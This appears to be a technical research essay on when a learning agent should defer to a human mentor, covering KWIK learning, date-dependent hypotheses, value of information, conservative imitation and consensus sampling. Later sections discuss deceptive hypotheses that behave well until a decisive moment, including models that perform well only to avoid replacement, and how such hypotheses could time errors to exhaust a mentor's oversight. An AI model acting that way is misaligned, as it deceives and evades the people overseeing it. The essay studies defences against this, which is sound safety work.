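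In this form, the claim extends to weighted votes and to query by committee. Splitting a hypothesis's weight between itself and a variant that diverges at T doesn't change the probability of a request at any step before T. Sharing the weight keeps the variants from outvoting a minority, but it doesn't trigger a request about the variants before T.

### Divergence by date and divergence by new input

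The candidate centres (3, 4) and (3, −4) diverge when an input off the axis arrives, whatever the date, whereas green and grue diverge at time t, whichever emerald arrives then.

A well-known experiment with a game-playing agent is an example of divergence by new input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that was in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the intended goal as "collect the coin" and the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". This agent had no deference trigger, but if it had kept both goals as hypotheses and asked whenever they implied different moves, it would have had no reason to ask during training. The divergence time would have been the first moment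 in a level with a moved coin when the two goals implied different moves. The researchers could have made that moment come earlier by putting such a level first, whereas no reordering can turn an emerald examined after t into one examined before t.

If two hypotheses depend only on the input and agree on a particular input today, they will agree every time it returns, so that input can never distinguish them. If their predictions also depend on the date, they can agree on an input for years and then disagree when it returns.

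The formal definition of KWIK learning allows only one of these cases unless the designer includes the date in the input. Li and colleagues define a hypothesis as a function from inputs to outputs, so without the date, no hypothesis can give different answers to the same input on different days. With noise-free labels, one label for an input x removes every hypothesis that disagrees with that label, and the learner never asks about x again.

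Suppose each input is just "an emerald", and the class contains only "green" and "blue". The learner asks once, gets the answer "green", and calls every later emerald green, including those after t. Because the class leaves out "grue", the learner assumes that the label never changes. If the label does change, the learner won't find out, because it sees labels only when it asks. The memorization algorithm, which Li and colleagues present as the simplest KWIK learner, has the same weakness even though it compares no hypotheses. It asks about each input the first time, stores the label, and repeats it whenever that input recurs.

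Changes by date matter in everyday science as well as in philosophy. Scorzato gives the example of a scientist who wonders whether an instrument was malfunctioning on a particular day. Such an assumption can explain away almost any reading, and scientists can check only a tiny fraction of such assumptions. An agent that relies on a sensor faces the same question every day. If its hypotheses can't depend on the date or the history, they can't include "the sensor worked until yesterday".

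The designer can include hypotheses that diverge later by making the date part of the input. But then no input ever repeats, so the memorization algorithm asks every time. When an enumeration learner asks depends on which changes the designer allowed. If the class allows a switch at any step, the learner asks about every emerald, and if the class allows none, the learner behaves as though the date were missing.

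Some cases fall between the two kinds. A photograph of a tank that goes into production in 2030 is a new input, and the hypotheses that disagree about it don't have to mention dates. But the learner can't receive that photograph before 2030, so when this pair diverges still depends on the calendar.

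## What an earlier question could reveal

A more sensitive trigger would not help, because even an agent that requested the correct output at every step would learn nothing before T about which of two hypotheses that agree until T is true. To find out earlier, the agent has to ask about something other than the current input.

Suppose an agent manages a firm's files. Its mentor, the office manager, has been telling it to delete drafts that are 30 days old. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under h, it should delete old drafts indefinitely. Under h′, it should delete them until an audit begins on 1 March and keep every draft from then on. It is January, and the agent gives h a weight of 0.9 and h′ a weight of 0.1.

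### The information in today's label

The *mutual information* between a hypothesis and an answer is the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. If Θ is the unknown true hypothesis and Y the answer, then

I(Θ; Y) = H(Θ) − Σ P(y) H(Θ | y) = H(Y) − Σ P(θ) H(Y | θ),

where H is entropy in bits. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a survey of how to choose experiments, uses this quantity as the expected information gain of an experiment. The second form is usually easier to compute, and with equal weights it is the mutual-information score for ensembles. As *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) notes, mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

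With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two hypotheses, the agent's uncertainty about which is correct is 0.47 bits. If it asks in January whether to delete today's 30-day-old draft, the mentor answers "yes" with probability 0.99 under either hypothesis, allowing for slips. The answer has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether or not we know which hypothesis is correct, so the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.

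Suppose the agent asks, still in January, "Should I delete a 30-day-old draft on 2 March?" The mentor answers "yes" with probability 0.99 under h and 0.01 under h′. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, which has an entropy of 0.49 bits. Subtracting the 0.08 bits that come from slips leaves 0.41 bits, most of the 0.47 bits the agent needs to distinguish h from h′. A "yes" reduces the weight of h′ from 10% to about 0.1%, and a "no" raises it to 92%.

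*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes that a learner choose the input with the largest value of this mutual information, where the hypotheses disagree most about the outcome. So disagreement is a sensible guide to what to ask, provided the learner considers inputs other than the one that has just arrived.

### Three things "asking" can mean

A KWIK learner asks for the current label, which can prevent a mistake today but can't separate h from h′ before T. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assigns one value to asking a question and another to acting and then hearing the user's correction. But if the mentor judges only the current deletion, corrections won't separate the hypotheses before March either, because they will be the same under h and h′.

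An agent can also ask about a hypothetical input, as in the question about 2 March. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this to learn what a user wants. Its example is a runaway train that a conductor can divert onto a second track. In the common cases, one track is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. A conductor who wants to minimize deaths and one who refuses to divert the train towards anybody would act the same way in all these cases, so labels for them can't show which rule the user holds. The system should therefore ask about a rare case, with people on both tracks but more on the current one.

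Reddy and colleagues find such cases by training a model of how situations unfold and searching it for imagined sequences of events on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. They also search for sequences that the models rate very high or very low, and for unfamiliar ones. In a navigation task with simulated users, the system learned to recognize all the unsafe states before it acted, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents produced by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

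The third possibility is to let the mentor handle today's drafts. This can prevent harm if the mentor knows something that the agent doesn't. A manager who knows about the audit might copy each draft to an archive before deleting it. If the agent's hypotheses are only rules about which drafts to delete, it learns nothing from the copying, which fits both equally well. It can learn from the copying if it also has hypotheses about the mentor. Suppose it expects a manager to copy a draft with probability 0.6 if an audit is coming and 0.05 otherwise. Seeing one copy then raises the weight of h′ from 10% to 57%, and watching the mentor handle one draft yields 0.13 bits on average.

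With these additions, h and h′ make different predictions about the mentor in January. But they still imply the same deletions, so a trigger that compares only the agent's own possible outputs will not fire. An agent that imitated the mentor might also copy the drafts without knowing why.

Handing over the whole decision can waste the agent's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible labels, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The machine has only the first feature and the expert has only the second. Each can narrow the answer to two labels and is right half the time, so a rule that uses the machine's feature to choose which of them decides is also right at most half the time. If the expert instead tells the machine the second feature, the machine always picks the right label. In the same way, the office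 manager could mention the audit and leave the filing to the agent.

### What an answer is worth

Bits measure how much an agent learns, without regard to whether it needs to know. *Value of information* measures the improvement in its decisions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this older idea from decision theory to language-model agents that have to choose between asking a user and acting. If b is the agent's current belief and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief, the value of a question q is

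VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

where b_y is the belief after answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that the value exceeds the cost of bothering the user.

Suppose the filing agent could set up a process in January that deletes old drafts for the rest of the year. This would save 10 hours of work if h is true and lose 50 if h′ is true. Without asking, the agent expects to save 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 hours, so it would go ahead. If it asks about 2 March first and goes ahead only after a "yes", it expects to save 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 50 = 8.86 hours. Asking about 2 March therefore adds 4.86 hours to the expected saving, while asking about today's draft adds nothing.

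If being wrong would waste only half an hour, the agent should set up the process even after a "no", and the question about March would be worthless despite its 0.41 bits. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has authority to do, nor the values of its later actions. Today's deletion is right under both hypotheses, so an agent has a reason to ask about March only if it considers consequences after March.

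Dong and colleagues have a language model assign probabilities to what the user might want and simulate how the user would answer each question in each case. Their method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions across a guessing game with low and high stakes, flight recommendation and online shopping. But it depends on the simulated answers, so if the model simulates the same reply to the March question under h and h′, it will give the question no value and not ask it.

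*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measures the value of handing over an action by its intervention advantage, which is the expected utility if an overseer steps in now minus the expected utility if the agent continues. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail and still differ greatly on this measure. For example, opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

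### When waiting is worth something

An agent that can't ask about the future may still be able to postpone a decision until it has seen more. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly when waiting is worthwhile. An in-context learner is a model that learns from the examples in its input without changing its weights. In the paper's test environment, each number from 1 to 16 has a label of 0 or 1, and noise flips 8% of the labels. The learner starts with threshold rules, which assign the label 1 to every number at or above some cutoff.

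In one history, a threshold at 4 fits everything except two labels of 0 at input 15, and input 16 has never come up. Input 15 may be an exception, in which case 16 should have the label 1. Or the true rule may be an interval, with the label 1 only from 4 to 14, in which case 16 should have the label 0. The exact posterior probability is 0.71 for an interval rule and 0.21 for an exception. The learner, which knows the next input, can keep its threshold, record the exception at a penalty of 0.5, start using interval rules at a penalty of 4, or, at a penalty of 0.1, defer the choice until it has seen one more label.

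These values are in *nats*, the units of the learner's score for accurate predictions (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 30 steps left and input 16 next, deferring is the best option, worth 0.33 nats more than the best immediate choice, or 0.43 before subtracting the penalty for deferring. With the same history but input 2 next, on which the exception and the interval predict the same label, the value of waiting is exactly zero and the learner should switch to interval rules at once.

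Li, Chen and colleagues also let the learner wait for up to three labels. When all three inputs could separate a rule from an exception, the second label added 0.045 nats on average and the third added 0.017. When the second and third labels were for inputs 2 and 3, they added less than 0.005 nats, except in histories with five anomalous inputs, where those two inputs were no longer neutral. So a longer wait is worth more only if it brings labels that can still separate the explanations. But a label on which two explanations agree can have value if it settles something else the decision depends on.

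Their bound on the wait shows the connection with divergence times. Let ϱ be the probability that the next observation is informative, and let I be the information an informative observation provides for telling the two explanations apart. To have at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, a learner must collect about 2.65 nats, so it must wait at least 2.65/(ϱI) steps on average. In this environment I is 2.05 nats, so the average wait is at least 13 steps if one observation in ten is informative. If ϱ is zero, as it is for h and h′ before T, no amount of waiting is enough.

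Models don't necessarily learn to account for whether the next input could separate the explanations. When it could, the probability of deferring changed by 0.29 for the optimal policy, but by at most 0.03 for the versions of OLMo 3 Instruct, a small open language model. Small networks trained in the environment responded correctly to prices and to the number of steps left, but mostly ignored the value of the next observation.

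### A joint distribution over answers

Taylor and colleagues sketch a joint distribution over answers as an alternative to explicit hypotheses. Such a distribution could help an agent find useful early questions. They refer readers to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for further discussion of the idea.

For the filing agent, such a distribution would include the answers to "Should I delete today's draft?" and "Should I delete a 30-day-old draft on 2 March?" With the numbers above, these answers are independent, so learning the first doesn't help predict the second. But the distribution would also cover questions such as "Will anyone outside the firm need our old drafts this year?" Suppose the mentor would say "yes" with probability 0.05 under h and 0.95 under h′. After a "yes", the probability that the agent should delete drafts in March drops from 0.89 to 0.33. The system could find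 this connection in the joint distribution without listing h and h′, and ask about outside use in January.

This approach also focuses on the answers the agent will need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that learning about a model's parameters can be a poor way to improve the predictions one cares about, and that a learner must consider which inputs it will need predictions for. A learner trying only to identify the true rule might ask about file formats that the firm never uses. But the list of relevant inputs has to extend far enough. If it stops in February, the question about March again has no value.

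### Finding the question

*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an Arbital post that Taylor and colleagues cite, shows how hard it is to choose the right question. In its example, a system predicts a human's answers to 100,000 questions a day, and the human has time to answer one. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The system's total error exceeds that of a good enough predictor by at most 10 bits. Choosing the question at random could lead to 1,000,000 bad days. Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000, because many equally likely models may each make a single odd prediction.

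If the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and good ones have at least a thousandth of the weight, asking the most contentious question each day limits the number of bad days to 1,000. An opaque predictor, such as a large neural network, has no such list. The system would instead need to know where its predictions are much worse than a good predictor's, and Christiano sees no clear way to estimate that. The difficulty is greatest when a bad hypothesis differs from the good one in only a few situations. *active learning for opaque predictors*, a forum summary of the problem, considers a bad hypothesis that has half of the weight and whose few differences are strategically chosen. An answer about any of those situations would eliminate it, but the system first has to find such a situation.

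Christiano's basic problem also assumes that each day's questions come from the same fixed distribution. This excludes hypotheses that diverge by date, since a question that first arises in March would not be among January's 100,000 questions. But he allows the system to draw training questions from elsewhere and to predict today's observations conditional on tomorrow's, and an agent concerned about hypotheses that diverge in March would need to do both.

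In a harder version, there is a question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions. They form a tree, in which a person answers a broad question by asking narrower ones. For instance, the number of 100-bit primes that begin with 10 is the number that begin with 100 plus the number that begin with 101. A comment on *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, proposes a shortcut. If two predictors disagree about the broad question, the system checks which of the narrower questions they disagree about, and continues down the tree until it finds the source of the disagreement. This takes about 100 steps, but it works only if the disagreement affects the answer at the top and no question in the tree is unsafe to put to a human. For example, the search would lead to the audit if it started with "Which drafts should we still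 have in December?" but not if it started with "What should I do with today's draft?"

### Whether the mentor can answer

A learner that searches freely for questions its hypotheses disagree on may produce ones that people can't understand, like the learner that composed unreadable handwritten characters. Arbital mentions drawing questions from a realistic model as a partial remedy, and Reddy and colleagues' system penalizes imagined events that are unlikely under its model. The penalty has to be strong enough to keep the questions understandable, but not so strong that the search misses the unusual cases that would separate the hypotheses. For example, a model trained on ordinary months may assign a very low probability to an audit that has never happened before.

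The mentor also has to know the answer. An office manager can say in January what should happen to drafts in March, because the answer depends on the firm's plans and obligations. But a gemologist can't say what colour the emeralds examined after t will be. The gemologist would make the same guess whether they are green or grue, so the guess wouldn't help show which they are.

Showing the mentor a predicted future may not help either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras will record and plans actions whose results look good to people. Some of those futures look excellent on camera but are catastrophic, for instance because the plan includes tampering with the cameras. A mentor who judges by the recording would approve of these futures as well as the good ones.

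Even a small gap in the mentor's knowledge can make a good question almost useless. Suppose that under h′ the manager usually forgets about the audit when answering in January and says "yes" to the March question with probability 0.90 instead of 0.01. The question then yields 0.016 bits of information instead of 0.41. A "yes" would reduce the weight of h′ only from 10% to 9%, and the agent would still delete the drafts.

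## When the first disagreement comes soon enough

On 1 March, the filing agent's two hypotheses disagree about that day's draft, so a disagreement trigger fires and the agent no longer needs to ask a hypothetical question. With auditors in the building, the manager is unlikely to forget the audit. The agent waits for the answer and keeps the draft. Its deletions in January and February were right under either hypothesis, so it lost nothing by not asking earlier.

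Late disagreement is harmless in this way if four conditions hold:

1. The true hypothesis is among those that the trigger compares.
2. The mentor can give the right answer before the agent has to act.
3. An output that is right for its own step does no harm later.
4. Waiting for the answer does no harm either.

If the hypotheses agree at some step, their shared output is right, as in KWIK learning, and the third condition ensures that it does no harm later. If they disagree, the agent waits safely and then follows the mentor's answer. An earlier request might have identified the true hypothesis sooner, but it wouldn't have changed any output. The third condition would fail if, for example, the auditors turned out to need drafts from January.

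Waiting also saves questions. Suppose the agent has hypotheses about 1,000 special cases, such as a lawsuit or a merger, and three of those cases come up this year. Asking about every case in advance takes 1,000 questions, while waiting takes three. Christiano (2016) likewise argues in *Handling adversarial errors* that learners in general may stay ignorant for a long time about things that don't appear in their data, but that this ignorance can't do any damage until those things appear.

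The second condition is most plausible where a person is already standing by. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and is ready to take over in tricky situations. Correcting the agent after it acts is a much weaker safeguard. Christiano calculates that if a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, "one" mistake means about 99 bad decisions followed by one that is corrected. If designers train a system for a month and then freeze it, nothing limits the number of bad decisions. So the trigger has to stay on for as long as the agent is in use.

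### The conservative imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an agent that copies its mentor and asks when it is unsure what the mentor would do. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Here nothing ever restarts, and the agent learns while it acts. Each hypothesis is a *policy*, which gives the probability of every action the mentor might take, given the whole history so far. It can therefore depend on the date. At each step, the agent does the following:

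1. It computes the weight of each hypothesis by Bayes' theorem, using only the steps at which the mentor acted.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α admits more hypotheses.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action.
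4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, it asks the mentor to act.

Suppose the filing agent has three hypotheses about the manager, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The second has 0.09/0.99, or about 9%, of the weight down to its rank, so it is in the top set. The third has only 1% and is out. Suppose also that the two remaining hypotheses nearly agree in January and conflict on 1 March:

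| | Delete | Keep | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: heavier hypothesis | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| January: lighter hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| January: agent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 March: heavier hypothesis | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| 1 March: lighter hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.95 | |
| 1 March: agent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If every hypothesis in the top set is deterministic, this rule is the same as enumeration. If they all agree that the mentor chooses at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, no probability is left for asking, so the agent chooses with those same probabilities.

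The minimum is what makes the agent safe. Let π(a) be the true probability that the mentor takes action a, and θ the probability that the agent asks. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the agent takes a on its own with probability at most π(a). It asks with probability θ, and the mentor then takes a with probability π(a). So the total probability of a is at most

π(a) + θπ(a) = (1 + θ)π(a).

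Suppose the lighter hypothesis is true. On 1 March, the manager would delete a draft with probability 0.05. With the agent in charge, the probability is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095. An agent that followed the heaviest hypothesis would delete the draft with probability 0.95. The imitator also never does anything the mentor would never do.

### What the theorems guarantee

This argument works only if the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that a true hypothesis with prior weight w stays there for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. The inverse of its weight starts at 1/w and doesn't rise on average as evidence comes in, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 99%.

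The agent also asks less and less. If there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the agent can't keep asking with, say, 10% probability forever. It can still make infinitely many requests, increasingly far apart. The bound is also enormous, about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for two actions and the same w and α.

The paper's last theorem concerns whole sequences of events. At each step, the imitator can raise the probability of an action by a factor of 1 + θ, and these factors multiply over a long run. The theorem shows that an event sufficiently improbable under the mentor stays improbable under the imitator, provided that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. With the numbers above, however, the theorem constrains an event only if its probability under the mentor is below about 10^(−1,600,000).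 Cohen, announcing the paper in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), thinks the bounds could be much tighter. For now, the theorem shows that safety of this kind is possible in principle, but it gives no usable figure for a real system.

### The travel agency

In a small simulation, the imitator does far better than these bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues imagine an employee of a travel agency who arranges restaurants for three clients. Each time, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic interior. For each client and each feature, she says "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 pairs of client and feature, there are 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses about her.

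A client quits once the record of recommendations fits some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits the first time a restaurant lacks one. The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It made about 487 requests per run, and no client ever quit. Somebody needs a restaurant at three steps in eight, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations and made the rest without asking.

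The example includes mild late divergence. Two of the clients each call at only one step in 16, and until they do, the imitator's ignorance of their tastes does no harm. But no hypothesis in the class changes with the date, and every recommendation the employee makes for a client is evidence about that client's tastes. So the example shows that a cautious imitator can limit its requests, but it doesn't test hypotheses that agree for years and then diverge.

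### Borrowed foresight

Late divergence should hurt an imitator less than an agent that plans for itself. If the manager copies drafts in January because she knows about the audit, an imitator can learn the habit even if none of its hypotheses includes an audit, because it only needs to predict what she does now. An agent that chose its actions by comparing their consequences would need a hypothesis that includes the audit, and would have to give it enough weight.

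An imitator can also refute a bad hypothesis more easily than a planner can. If a hypothesis about the mentor is wrong about today's action, the agent asks the mentor, whose action counts against the hypothesis. In a planner, Cohen notes, a hypothesis can be wrong again and again about actions the agent never takes. For example, it might predict disaster whenever the agent archives a file, and if the agent therefore never archives one, the prediction is never tested.

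But an imitator can't foresee anything that its mentor doesn't, and it learns about a change in the mentor only through requests. If the manager first hears of the audit in February and starts copying drafts, the imitator will notice only if it asks, and by then it may ask very rarely. It needs a hypothesis in its top set that predicts the manager's change in February, and that hypothesis has to cause a request in time.

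### Hypotheses that err once

A disagreement trigger does worst against hypotheses that predict perfectly until an error would do the most harm. Christiano describes two ways they could arise. Training might select a model with its own goals that performs well only because poor performance would lead to its replacement. Or a learner might take seriously the idea that it is in a simulation, which would look exactly like the real world until the simulators changed something.

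Under the four conditions, the agent eliminates a single hypothesis of this kind with one request, made when the hypothesis departs from the truth. A large number of them is harder to deal with. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano describes a case with N hypotheses about the mentor, of which one is true, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At most steps, one bad hypothesis differs from the rest, a different one each time. At one step, which the agent can't identify in advance, all the remaining bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action.

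Suppose an agent starts with five hypotheses, one of which is true. At the first step, four agree and one disagrees. The majority is right, but the agent asks anyway and eliminates the other hypothesis. The same happens at the next step, with three against one. At the third step, the two remaining bad hypotheses agree with each other and the true one disagrees. An agent that had learned to trust the majority would cause a catastrophe here, so the agent has to ask whenever its hypotheses disagree. If each bad hypothesis is wrong at a different step, the agent makes N − 1 requests, the most that enumeration ever makes.

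If the N hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one has weight w = 1/N, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w. The total error of ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The difference is huge when w is small, and Christiano thinks the prior probability of a correct model of a human is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

Cohen accepts the example but doubts that it resembles a real learner's situation for most of its history. Early on, most wrong hypotheses are wrong about almost everything. If the agent first observes a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the true one will have predicted something different. Each observation then eliminates a large share of them, and the true hypothesis's weight grows exponentially. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent begin by watching the mentor for a while. Learning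 slows only when the remaining hypotheses all predict well and err at different times. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses left, one answer may raise the true hypothesis's weight only from 1/1,000 to 1/999.

Cohen and Christiano also disagree about whether bad hypotheses would err at separate moments. Cohen expects many of them to err at the same moments, because some moments offer much more influence than others, and one request to the mentor would then eliminate the whole group. If the hypotheses contain agents with goals, none of these agents gains by sacrificing itself to use up the mentor's patience. Christiano replies that a moment when many hypotheses would err is a poor time for any of them to do so if the agent is sure to ask the mentor then. If there are a billion competent bad hypotheses and the mentor will answer at most a billion requests, at least one hypothesis should be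 able to do as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. This seems right if the hypotheses are that competent, but the agent may still ask the mentor at the moments that offer the best opportunities for harm.

### A threshold for harmful hypotheses

An agent can make fewer requests if its designer is willing to assume that harmful hypotheses have little weight in total. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed such a rule in the same discussion, for a choice between two outputs, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. It has two parameters:

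- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The agent discards every hypothesis below δ at the start.
- All the harmful hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε.

Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for 1. The agent outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0. It outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0. Otherwise it asks.

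If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, 0 would still have more weight than 1 without the harmful hypotheses, so the harmless ones would have chosen 0 by themselves. Kosoy assumes that a predictor with only harmless hypotheses is safe, so this output is safe too. It can still be wrong, since most of the harmless hypotheses may be mistaken.

To count the requests, let M = p₀ + p₁ be the total surviving weight, which starts at 1 or less. The agent asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side weighs at most (M + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side, which leaves a new total M′ with

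M′ ≤ (M + ε)/2, and therefore M′ − ε ≤ (M − ε)/2.

Each request thus at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε. After about log₂(1/ε) requests, M is at most 2ε. From then on, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ, so there can be at most 2ε/δ more. The total is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives at most 7 + 20 = 27 requests. Enumeration could need 999, because up to 1,000 hypotheses can each have a weight of at least 0.001. But in Christiano's case with N equal hypotheses, ε/δ is N − 1, and the rule saves no requests.

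Christiano agrees that this settles the number of requests when mentors are deterministic. For mentors who act partly at random, he expects a term of order (ε/δ)², because a harmful hypothesis could then make many small changes to the probabilities instead of one obvious error. Cohen is slightly less sure that the argument extends to them at all, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum. Kosoy had earlier raised a different worry, that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis.

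### How large ε/δ might be

The rule is practical only if ε/δ is fairly small. If shorter hypotheses get more weight, this ratio doubles for each bit by which the true hypothesis is longer than the harmful ones. A mentor who answers one request a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, can answer 120,000 a year. A gap of 17 bits would take this mentor about a year, and a gap of 40 bits would take millions of years.

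Christiano gives a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. Cohen expects the opposite. A harmful model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler on its own. Christiano answers that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it. A goal-directed model might compress a human in this way.

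*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski 2021) agrees with Christiano here. Demski knows of no way to prove that harmful models must be more complex than harmless ones, and considers this the central problem. A short piece of added code might turn any harmless hypothesis into a harmful one, and if the data already describe people with goals, a model can represent goals with little extra complexity.

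A high ratio doesn't by itself imply many requests. As Cohen points out, one harmful hypothesis that weighs n times as much as the truth still causes only one request. The ratio matters because it allows many different harmful hypotheses. Christiano replies that if one of them is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, since one can always add bits. But variants with meaningless extra bits would all err at the same moment, and a single answer would eliminate them all. The extra bits increase the number of requests only if they change when the hypothesis errs. This is easy to arrange, because a date takes few bits to write down, but the number of such variants can't exceed the number of moments at which an error is possible.

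Nobody has measured ε/δ for a real learning system, and both sides rely on intuitions about programs that nobody can write down. A designer who used this rule would therefore have to guess the ratio, and underestimating ε would remove the guarantee without warning.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the question of prior weights. They start with k generative models and assume that at least s of these are safe, though the designer needn't know which. The designer must also be able to compute the probability that each model gives to any output. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

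1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Find the s models that give y the lowest probabilities, and average those probabilities. Divide the result by the average over all k models, and return y with that probability.
3. If step 2 returns nothing, try again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

In each round, the probability of drawing y is its average probability over all k models. Multiplying by the ratio in step 2 cancels this average, so the probability of returning y in that round is the average of its s lowest probabilities among the models. This is at most its average probability over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds shows that the probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

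Suppose three models produce a dangerous answer to some prompt with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.5. With s = 2 and R = 10, the risk is at most 1%. If two of the three had a probability of 0.5, the average for the safest two would be about 0.25, and the bound would exceed 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. Setting s = 1 would help, because one safe model is then enough. With s = 1 and one round, the algorithm returns each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the conservative imitator's rule. But a lower s makes the algorithm abstain more often.

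Under consensus sampling, models that behave safely until a certain date can't control the output on that date if s others remain safe. But the safe models' outputs must overlap, or the algorithm will abstain from nearly everything. The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so small risks can add up over many prompts. And since the algorithm doesn't eliminate models after a disagreement, an unsafe model can keep causing abstentions.

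### Whether a sound hypothesis survives

Demski uses "consensus algorithm" as a general name for disagreement triggers, whether they compare a learner's 100 best hypotheses or the results of 100 training runs. If one of the 100 is harmless and always at least as accurate as the rest, the harmful ones can only agree with it or block the answer.

This requires a set large enough to include a safe system. Demski estimates that if 10% of training runs produce a safe system, about ten runs would give a high chance of including one. But ten independent runs give a 65% chance, and a 99% chance takes 44. If only 0.01% of runs are safe, a 99% chance takes about 46,000, and the learner has to run all the resulting systems for every answer. Demski doubts that the runs are independent, because whatever makes a training method unsafe probably affects every run. In that case, even a very large set might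 contain no safe system.

The safe hypothesis must also predict as well as its rivals. Suppose a harmless hypothesis and a harmful one start with equal weight, and only the harmful one captures a habit the manager has in naming files. The harmful hypothesis gives each name she chooses a probability of 0.9, and the harmless one gives it 0.5, so each name multiplies the odds in favor of the harmful hypothesis by 1.8. After 20 names, the harmful hypothesis has about 127,000 times the weight of the harmless one, which falls out of the top set if α = 0.00001. This excludes the only hypothesis that would have disagreed later, based on file names that have nothing to do with safety.

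The theorem about the top set rules this out for a hypothesis that is exactly true, because no rival can be expected to outpredict the truth for long, but it doesn't rule it out for a merely harmless approximation. Cohen argues in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that exact truth is a reasonable assumption for imitation, since the imitator can be bigger than the mentor it models. Demski doesn't find this realistic. Even if only 100 neurons mattered, each with ten possible states, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ configurations to consider. Cohen and colleagues concede in the paper that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that the imitator would be safe if the best approximation to the mentor were safe, but they don't prove it.

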